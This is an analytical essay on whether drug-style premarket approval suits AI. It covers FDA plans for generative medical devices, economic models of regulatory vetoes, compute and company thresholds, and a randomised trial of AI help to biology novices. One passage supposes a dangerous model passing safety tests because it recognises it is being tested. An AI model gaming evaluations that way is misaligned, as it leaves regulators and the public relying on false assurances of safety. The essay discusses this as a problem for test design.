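The agency proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the device acts, from offering information, through directing the user towards an action, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics relays several of the FDA's examples:

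| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Device directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Device acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving stroke treatment |

A maker could not lower its device's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can drift from general information into instructions for the patient. It would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm too.

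Covington points out that the FDA has not matched the grid's regions to the three existing risk classes for devices or to particular amounts of evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in its comment to the agency, supports the two axes but warns that sharp lines between regions would lead firms to design products to fit the lines instead of to address the risk. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

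### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment modeled on how doctors qualify. Medical boards test a doctor's knowledge and judgment on a sample of cases, and supervised practice follows. The FDA cites two studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules, RAPS reports.

The assessment would start with benchmarks. Innolitics describes ten elements of this benchmarking, and the maker would use those that suit the device's intended use and risk. Some concern safety, such as whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its role when a user tries to manipulate it, and indicates when it is uncertain. Others concern clinical skill, including calculating doses by weight or kidney function. Testers would also repeat and rephrase questions to check that the answers stay consistent, and compare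 results across dialects and levels of literacy. If a device carries out tasks by itself, they would also test whether it detects errors in its tools and stops for human approval before an irreversible step.

Clinical confirmation would follow, by one or more of five methods:

- running the device on past patients' records;
- "shadow deployment", in which it works on live cases but clinicians do not see its output;
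- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- expert review of its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, sometimes randomised.

The last exposes patients to the most risk, and the FDA would not always require it.

Part of this resembles the fixed endpoint of a drug trial. Makers would specify methods and pass marks in advance, and the graders would be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA would apply the same rule to a language model used as a grader. Innolitics favours such graders because expert time is expensive. It suggests that doctors could mark 1,000 reports by hand and a model trained on their marks could grade the rest. That would make a test of 3,000 conversations affordable, but the doctors would have to keep checking the grader, since it may miss the same errors as the device.

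The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of questions. In the paper, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Suppose the median clinician agrees with the panel in 85 cases out of 100 and the device agrees in 88. The device beats the median clinician but still disagrees with the panel in 12 cases. According to WSGR, another law firm, the FDA also asks whether testers should sometimes compare the device with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. Under that test, a mediocre chatbot could pass in a town without a psychiatrist but fail in a teaching hospital.

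A device maker normally derives its pass marks from design requirements, which state what the product must do. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticises the FDA for discussing how to test a generative device without explaining how to write those requirements when outputs vary and the product keeps changing. Lenz argues that the FDA should explain this before it discusses risk and assessment. Without such guidance, a maker can publish its pass mark in advance and still have no good reason for choosing 90 per cent over 80. The Chamber of Commerce proposes dropping the word "competency" and testing defined clinical tasks, which would address part of the problem and make the review more like that of the eye tool.

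### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the maker monitors it closely after release. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks on a schedule, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper, arguing that a premarket study tests one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm acknowledges that the change would save its industry money.

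Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with it. Existing guidance allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to use that option. Biogen's abandoned confirmatory trial of aducanumab is a reason for such caution. Monitoring software is cheaper than a drug trial and can run without recruiting anyone, so a device maker has fewer excuses for not following through. Someone still has to decide which results would take the product off the market.

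Many device makers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update at any time. A change plan works poorly for these updates because the device maker neither chooses them nor knows what they contain. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering controls ranging from internal records to authorisation before an update takes effect. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night, which would detect a decline from an unannounced change within a day if the test covers the skill that got worse.

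The agency also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would confidentially give the FDA details of the model's training data and known failures, and promise to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had arrived by the autumn, with widely differing advice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of ordinary chatbots, whether or not companies sell them for health. The FDA does not review those chatbots, even though many people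 use them for mental health support.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a separate proposal from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA. He wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that these models are neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. The centres can see both a model's output and the patient's later record, which makes monitoring easier. But they would also be checking their own products, so the rules would need to require some outside review.

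### Patients first, authorisation later

A pilot called TEMPO already lets some devices reach patients before the FDA has authorised them. *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the FDA notice that created it, ties the pilot to ACCESS, a Medicare programme that links payment for managing chronic conditions to results. The FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, which may include premarket authorisation and the rules on informed consent and ethics review for research. It expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, covering conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression.

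The agency excludes devices that could pose a serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The ordinary rules still apply outside ACCESS. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, manufacturers must collect data from real use and are expected to apply for authorisation eventually. They propose their own performance goals and statistical plan, and may have to report about every six months.

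The FDA announced the first participant in the TEMPO pilot, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom, in July 2026. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. MedTech Dive reports that by September the participants included Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

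TEMPO requires less evidence beforehand than accelerated approval, which requires a drug's sponsor to prove an effect on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA compensates by limiting the risk and the number of firms. The pilot also avoids the problem of grading open-ended replies, because the FDA can look at patients' blood pressure or depression scores, which are fixed measures even when every conversation with the device is different. But these measures will be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people tend to join such programmes when their condition is bad, and many would improve somewhat anyway.

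### From a device to a general-purpose model

The FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than try to approve the foundation model inside it, because prompts, safeguards and the user interface can all change how the same model performs. A regulator of frontier models could borrow much of this method, including independent graders, sealed test data and repeated tests after each update. It could also require tests of the system that customers will use, with its tools and safeguards in place.

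Premarket approval for general-purpose AI models could not rely on a sample of typical users, as the eye tool's study does. That study can estimate how often the tool will err because its 1,000 patients resemble the people who will use it, and nearly all of them want a correct answer. A person who wants a model's help with a weapon chooses the questions and can keep rephrasing them until one works, so an average over typical users would be a poor measure of that risk. The FDA's proposed tests of manipulation come closer to measuring it, but they are meant to keep a medical device within its role, and a general-purpose model has no such role.

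Change control for frontier models would also need a different limit. The eye tool's maker may improve the tool as long as its use stays the same, whereas a frontier developer retrains a model largely so that it can do more. A regulator could set a ceiling for scores on specified tests of dangerous capabilities, and let the developer release updates without new approval while scores stay below it. Minor updates could then avoid a full review, but each major model would probably still need one, because greater general ability is likely to raise some of those scores too.

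## Carpenter and Ezell: does drug-style approval fit frontier AI?

Besides good tests, drug regulators need a product that stays the same, firms they can find and experiments they can see. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, asked in 2024 whether a regulator of frontier AI would have these three things. They conclude that approval regulation, "simplistically applied", would fit frontier AI badly, though new policies or changes in the industry could improve the fit. They take no position on whether approval regulation serves medicine well.

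### Why firms test more when a veto follows

A veto gives firms a reason to test and also lets the regulator influence how they test, because the regulator can withhold approval until the results are good enough to use. A regulator that can only order tests has to pursue firms that run them badly. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of a firm's cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's review.

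The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute thinks AI companies have less reason, because the richest can treat fines as a routine expense.

Carpenter and Ting (2007) had earlier modeled the incentive mathematically in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, as a game between a firm and a regulator. Neither knows the product's quality, a number between 0 and 1, but the firm starts with a better estimate. The firm can run up to two tests, each of which costs money and publicly succeeds or fails. It then submits the product or drops it. Approval earns the firm an amount equal to the product's quality, so the firm gains from approval even if the product is mediocre. The regulator wants to approve only products whose quality is above a threshold, *k*.

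The following numbers, invented for illustration, fit those assumptions. The firm's early knowledge is equivalent to five past trials. A promising product succeeded in two of them, for an expected quality of 0.40, and a weak one succeeded in one, for 0.20. Approval requires an expected quality of at least 0.42. Without a veto, the firm would launch either product at once, since a test would cost money and could not raise its income. A veto forces it to test. One success lifts the promising product to three out of six, or 0.50, which is enough for approval. The weak product reaches only 0.33 after one success and needs a second to reach 0.43.

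The regulator sees the test results but not the firm's early knowledge. If half of all products are promising, two-thirds of those that succeed in a first test will be promising, and the group's average quality will be 0.44. The regulator does best to approve them all, including the third that are not promising. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. Carpenter and Ting also checked the model against 25 years of FDA drug approvals. Wrong approvals were rarer for larger firms, as the model predicts under certain conditions, although data of this kind cannot prove the cause.

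### How strong a passed test must be

The economists Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, simplify the product to either good or bad. Their model contains a rule for a regulator that must decide now. Let *p* be the probability that an AI model is safe, *B* the benefit of approving a safe one and *L* the loss from approving a dangerous one. Rejection counts as zero. Approval is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and this is at least zero when

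*p* ≥ *L* / (*B* + *L*).

For example, if *B* is 1 and *L* is 9, the bar is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose that before any test the regulator puts the probability of safety at 0.7, or odds of 2.33 to 1. To reach the bar, a passed test must multiply those odds by about 3.9, so a safe model must be about 3.9 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Even if every safe model passes, no more than 26 per cent of dangerous models can pass.

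Suppose the real test is weaker, and half the dangerous models pass. Out of 100 models, 70 are safe and pass, and 15 of the 30 dangerous ones pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 70/85, or 0.82, probability of being safe. The regulator should still refuse, because approving it would lose 0.76 on average. A second test of the same quality would raise the probability to just over 0.90, but only if a dangerous model's chance of passing it did not depend on the first result. A model that passed the first test because it recognised it was being tested would probably pass the second as well.

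The answer depends heavily on *L*. If the loss is 99 instead of 9, the bar rises to 0.99, and a safe model must be 42 times likelier to pass than a dangerous one. Drug reviewers can estimate the loss from a drug that damages the liver, but careful people's estimates of the loss from an AI catastrophe could easily differ by a factor of ten. Two regulators with identical test results could therefore reach opposite decisions.

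Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that can keep asking for more evidence. Because the firm pays for the research, the regulator sets its bar above the minimum. The firm then gives up sooner after bad results, and some good products never reach the market. Both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat lower bar, because firms then persist for longer. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that the FDA has worked roughly this way since 1962. This adds an economic argument for fixed endpoints to the statistical one. An AI regulator that has to redesign its tests for each generation of models would struggle to make such a commitment believable.

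Their result has an exception when research or delay is expensive enough. Society then does better if the regulator must decide on the evidence the firm brings, because a regulator that can demand more ignores what the extra testing costs. But the firm will then stop testing as soon as its evidence is enough for approval. That would encourage an AI developer to end its search for dangerous capabilities early.

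### What medicine has in place

These models assume a definite product, tests that the regulator can see and a veto that the firm cannot evade. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this roughly true of drugs:

| Condition | How medicine meets it |
|---|---|
| Identifiable product | The law regulates a particular molecule or device |
| Identifiable firms | A sponsor files the application and answers for it |
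| Measurable risks | Researchers know most of the likely harms and can count cases |
| Visible testing | Sponsors tell the FDA about trials, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part |
| Visible development | Insurers pay for recognised products, and police pursue illegal makers |
| An industry a regulator can watch | Few firms work on any one disease, and doctors control prescriptions |

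Governments created some of these conditions. For example, the law defines an investigational drug and requires its sponsor to report to the FDA. An AI law could also create some of the missing conditions, so their absence is not always a reason to delay regulation.

### Which changes make a new model

An AI model may change between testing and use, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. A customer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Another company can add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and guides it through long tasks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either step can change the risk of a model that a regulator has already approved. Conversely, a new model may be so similar to an old one that a fresh review would achieve little.

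*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Carpenter (2024), explains why the definition is hard to get right. If it is too broad, the regulator must spread its inspectors over so many models that they miss real dangers, but if it is too narrow, dangerous models escape review. The number of products to review could multiply through models that build other models, or through low-rank adaptation, which takes little compute because it adjusts a model by training only a small set of added numbers.

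Unclear boundaries also weaken the evidence. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If ten companies run ten modified versions of a model, a regulator learns less about the other nine from an accident with one.

### Harms without a case count

Researchers have studied drug-related liver damage for decades. They can detect it with blood tests or scans, count the cases and describe what usually follows. Carpenter compares this with the simplest model insurers use. If harmful events occur at an average rate λ and each causes harm μ on average, the expected harm over a time *t* is λμ*t*. A regulator can estimate both numbers for liver damage, but nobody has data on either for an AI system that takes over a power grid, one of Carpenter's examples.

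The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may pose a harder problem because nobody can list all the possible events. They warn against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

Developers look for unknown dangers partly by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to bank stress tests. Both can reveal what would happen in a bad scenario, but only if somebody has imagined that scenario. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

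To widen the range of scenarios, Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", the detailed description of harms that have not yet happened, much as military planners use war games and even novels. The idea has some precedent, since pharmacologists had to describe poisoning before they could measure it. It could give testers more to look for but cannot supply the missing probabilities. In both versions of the argument, a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rule. The approval formula shows why, because the bar approaches 1 as *L* grows without limit, and no test could then clear a model for release.

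### Tests and developers out of sight

The makers of the best-known AI models are easy to identify, but regulators know far less about how these firms work than about banks, which file hundreds of figures every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Regulated firms also set up departments to deal with their regulator, and these departments produce much of the information the regulator uses.

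Responsibility is also divided between the developer and the companies that deploy the model. The developer trains the model, but another company may put it into a product, choose the safeguards and monitor the users. That company affects the risk, yet it may lack the skill and access to test the model properly. If the developer publishes the weights, a regulator may not be able to find everyone who deploys the model, let alone check on them.

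A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and outside specialists, so a sponsor can hardly hide one. A developer can test a model on its own computers and may not record the details. Carpenter and Ezell sketch several ways a regulator could decide with incomplete information. It might see only some of a laboratory's tests, review the original model but not a modified one, or never learn that the laboratory exists. The largest projects are harder to hide, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators can notice.

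An unreleased AI model can be dangerous in a way that an unreleased drug rarely is, because anyone who steals its weights can run it anywhere. A veto over release does not remove that danger, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or before a data centre may store such models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing earlier approval in steps. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe enough, and eventually they might need permission, as for a rocket launch.

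Early approval would reduce the danger from theft but worsen the evidence problem. The regulator would have no finished model to test and would have to judge a forecast of its capabilities instead.

A national regulator's veto also applies only within its own country. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and harm from a model can spread across borders. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs. They do not think a race to the bottom is inevitable. European drug rules were once looser than American ones but later moved towards the American standard. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a country can block pharmacy sales of an unapproved drug far more easily than downloads of an unapproved model.

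### The verdict and the reply from history

Carpenter and Ezell see two obstacles as the greatest for drug-style approval of frontier AI. The first is enforcing rigorous testing and limits on development and release. The second, which they consider perhaps the most important, is that approval regulation works with large samples and well-defined risks, and evaluations of catastrophic AI risks have neither.

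Carpenter and Ezell answer that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and device regulation about half a century. Governments could start with lighter rules, such as a register of models and a system for reporting accidents, and use what they learn to design stricter ones. Carpenter's draft suggests questions that a register could help answer, such as how much useful evidence a minimal duty to disclose produces and how often developers train models without permission.

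But drug regulators learned partly from disasters such as the poisoned elixir and thalidomide, after which governments could still change the law. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might leave no such chance. Gradual learning therefore suits frequent, limited harms such as fraud better than a single catastrophe. Regulators also need to learn faster than they did with drugs, because frontier models may change more in two years than a class of drugs does in twenty.

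### What has eased and what has hardened since 2024

The product has become harder to define. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the line at 10²⁶ operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below California's line.

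Inference compute is the computing power a model uses after training, when it answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every existing compute threshold counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference compute. The paper also cites four ways Pistillo and Villalobos identified to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model it already has, or use more inference compute.

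Even training compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. If a covered model is used to develop a more efficient design, a regulator must decide whether to cover the next model that uses the design. Lawmakers could answer each question, but developers would have a reason to arrange their work around the answers.

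A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the compute of today's largest model will be one sixteenth of the largest model's compute in two years. LawAI, a legal research institute, supports thresholds but agrees that governments will have to update them.

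Regulators in several places can now see more of what AI developers are doing than they could when drug-style licensing first came up in Congress, but they still depend largely on compute figures that the developers report themselves. A 2023 executive order made American developers report large training runs and some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order at least showed that governments can run such a scheme. In Britain, a government institute tests models before release, with their developers' agreement.

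Measurement of catastrophic risk has improved less. Developers run more capability evaluations than they used to, but they still cannot check the scores against real catastrophes.

Foreign development has become a greater obstacle to drug-style approval. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare places Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi "at or near the frontier", despite three years of American limits on chip exports. Developers publish the weights of many of these models, so even if they trail by some months, someone who cannot get a capability from an unapproved American model may soon find it in a free Chinese one. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the American government blamed smuggled chips and fraudulent access to American companies' models, and responded with trade and sanctions measures. An approval law would not cover the smuggling or the fraudulent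 access.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the product, which avoids having to define the product. Their sample law covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plan to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and such firms change more slowly than their models do. The high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups.

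Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A manufacturer can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail. American law therefore regulates banks largely as institutions. A frontier developer may leave a valuable algorithm unprotected, hire a saboteur, or use an unreleased model internally in a way that creates new risks. A review of a single model before release would miss all of these.

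Under their approach, the law would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company could report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in its systems, and on the tests it used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or add serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

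This is a better basis for continuing supervision than a compute threshold. It also avoids a perverse incentive. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate dangerous models from firms behind the frontier. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they expect that governments would have to strengthen critical infrastructure and perhaps restrict who may possess some models.

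*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable", partly because of this gap. The report cites DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model. It adds that such thresholds may catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The sample law does not address the first objection, but it partly addresses the second by counting only spending on general-purpose AI.

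A government could instead define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would cover a capable small developer regardless of how much it spent, but a company might not know whether the law applied until it had built and tested its system.

Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Truth on the Market notes, and the spending rule would very probably cover the company. The proposal predates that job, and its arguments do not depend on who makes them. The proposal is compatible with both light and strict rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples range from simple disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear power stations, with operating licences and constant inspection.

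Premarket approval would need something close to the stricter end. A regulator could license the company after examining its security, staff and testing procedures, and suspend the licence if these deteriorated. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so the regulator would also need the power to stop a particular release. It could tie that power to the "substantial capability gain" that triggers disclosure in the Carnegie proposal. Someone would then have to decide how large a gain counts as substantial, and which test should measure it.

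## A randomised trial of AI help with laboratory biology

A regulator could measure a dangerous gain in capability by giving a model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing what the two groups can do. The closest equivalent so far to a Phase III drug trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 beginners with some of the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier public studies had mostly tested planning on paper, and the few in laboratories were small or short.

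### How the trial worked

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. All took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group, using public random numbers issued at times the team had registered beforehand.

Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read forums. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The team blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results.

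Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The team chose materials that could not be combined into a dangerous organism.

The primary endpoint was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus), and the team registered it before the participants started. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

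Other parts of the plan changed too. The team registered its full analysis plan after the trial had begun, and replaced the original statistical test because too few participants were succeeding for it to be reliable. After the last session, it cut the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of the original because it had given participants too little material to reach the old one. The analysts still did not know who was in which group, so they could not pick changes that favoured one result. But the changes show how hard it is to set a pass mark for a task that few beginners have tried.

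The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

### What the AI group achieved

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
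| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the primary result is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

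The result for regular attenders meets the trial's 5 per cent threshold, which is twice as lenient as the usual one for drugs. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 1.25 per cent. Leaving out the people who dropped out also weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

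Other results also suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group grew its cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more of its members than of the other group reached the step. The step counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who fails an early step also misses the later ones. In an analysis they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely interpretation is that AI helped modestly with the early stages, though the trial does not prove it.

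The models often made mistakes in the DNA task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

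### Why a safety claim needs a margin

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect help from AI, and it did not detect any on the primary endpoint. A developer seeking approval would instead have to show that any help is too small to matter. If "no significant difference" were enough, the developer could pass by running a small, sloppy trial.

A regulator can prevent this by setting in advance the largest uplift it will tolerate, called the margin. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. A model tested in a small trial then tends to fail, because the interval is wide. Drug regulators use the same method in non-inferiority trials, where a firm must show that its new drug is not much worse than an old one.

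The conclusion drawn from these results depends heavily on the margin chosen. Newcombe's method, a standard one, gives a confidence interval for the difference in completion rates that runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher.

| Largest uplift allowed | Upper end of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 7 points | Pass |
| 5 percentage points | 7 points | Fail |
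| Twice the success rate | 2.62 times | Fail |

Anyone who chose the margin today could therefore choose the verdict.

A stricter margin also requires a larger trial. Suppose AI makes no difference and 6.6 per cent of people succeed either way. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing a 5-point margin, the trial would need about 520 people in each group. For a 2-point margin, it would need about 3,200 in each group. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to run the trial. Most of that cost was fixed, so a trial with ten times as many people would cost less than ten times as much, but it would need enough laboratory benches for all of them.

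Even if nobody in a trial succeeds, the true success rate could be high enough to matter. Suppose 60 people try a task with a model's help and all fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is 4.9 per cent. So the true rate could be about one in twenty. The upper 95 per cent limit on the rate after *n* attempts without a success is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If a thousand people tried the task in earnest, a 5 per cent rate would mean about 50 successes. The limit holds only if the attempts were independent and the participants resembled the people the regulator is worried about.

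### Which users, which comparison, how much

Beginners are fairly easy to recruit, but they may be the wrong people to test. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A trained team starts much closer to success, so a little help could matter more. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are scarce and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

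A regulator would also have to define the comparison group. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the ordinary internet, which is becoming an artificial baseline as search engines build AI in. A developer could reasonably ask to be compared with the best older model, since that comparison would show what its release changes. But if each new model raises the success rate by 3 points over the last one and the margin is 5, every model passes, and after five releases the rate has risen by 15 points. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the internet without AI as a permanent baseline, even though fewer and fewer people would work that way.

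Tasks must be harmless, so they can only stand in for the dangerous work. They must also be moderately difficult, because a task that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot show a difference between the groups. In 2025, growing cells proved easier than experts expected, while assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder. With that experience, a regulator could now set tasks and pass marks and keep them unchanged for several years.

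It would also have to specify whether participants use the model with its safeguards on. A trial without safeguards measures what the model can do, including for someone who steals it or gets round the filters, while a trial with safeguards measures the product, which can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November 2026.

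The acceptable level of uplift depends on how many people would attempt an attack. An increase of five percentage points in the success rate would mean one more successful attack among 20 would-be attackers, and 100 more among 2,000. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people would try, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift. METR mentions 15 points as an example of a result from which policymakers would learn something new, but does not propose it as a limit.

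So uplift can be a fixed endpoint for one kind of user, one baseline and one set of tasks. But setting the margin requires a judgment about how much risk to accept, which more trials will not provide.

### Eight weeks of testing, six weeks between models

According to METR, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. For this trial, a team of four spent most of a year or more setting up the study. The sessions in Cambridge then took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the team gave the AI group access to two of them partway through, which changed the treatment being tested.

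Releases have not slowed down. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The longest gap between these releases was 48 days, too short for a trial like the one in Cambridge.

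METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model in between. The proposal requires releases to be reversible, so it would not suit models with published weights.

### Question sets, expert panels and planning exercises

Anthropic describes the quicker tests it uses to judge whether a model has reached two capability thresholds in the system cards it publishes with its models. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

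Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives these results, among others:

| Test | Mark set by Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA design test, 10 pathogens | All criteria met for all 10 | Met for 1 |
| RNA sequence design | 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded |
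| Biology experts' rating of uplift, 0 to 4 | None stated | Median of 2 |

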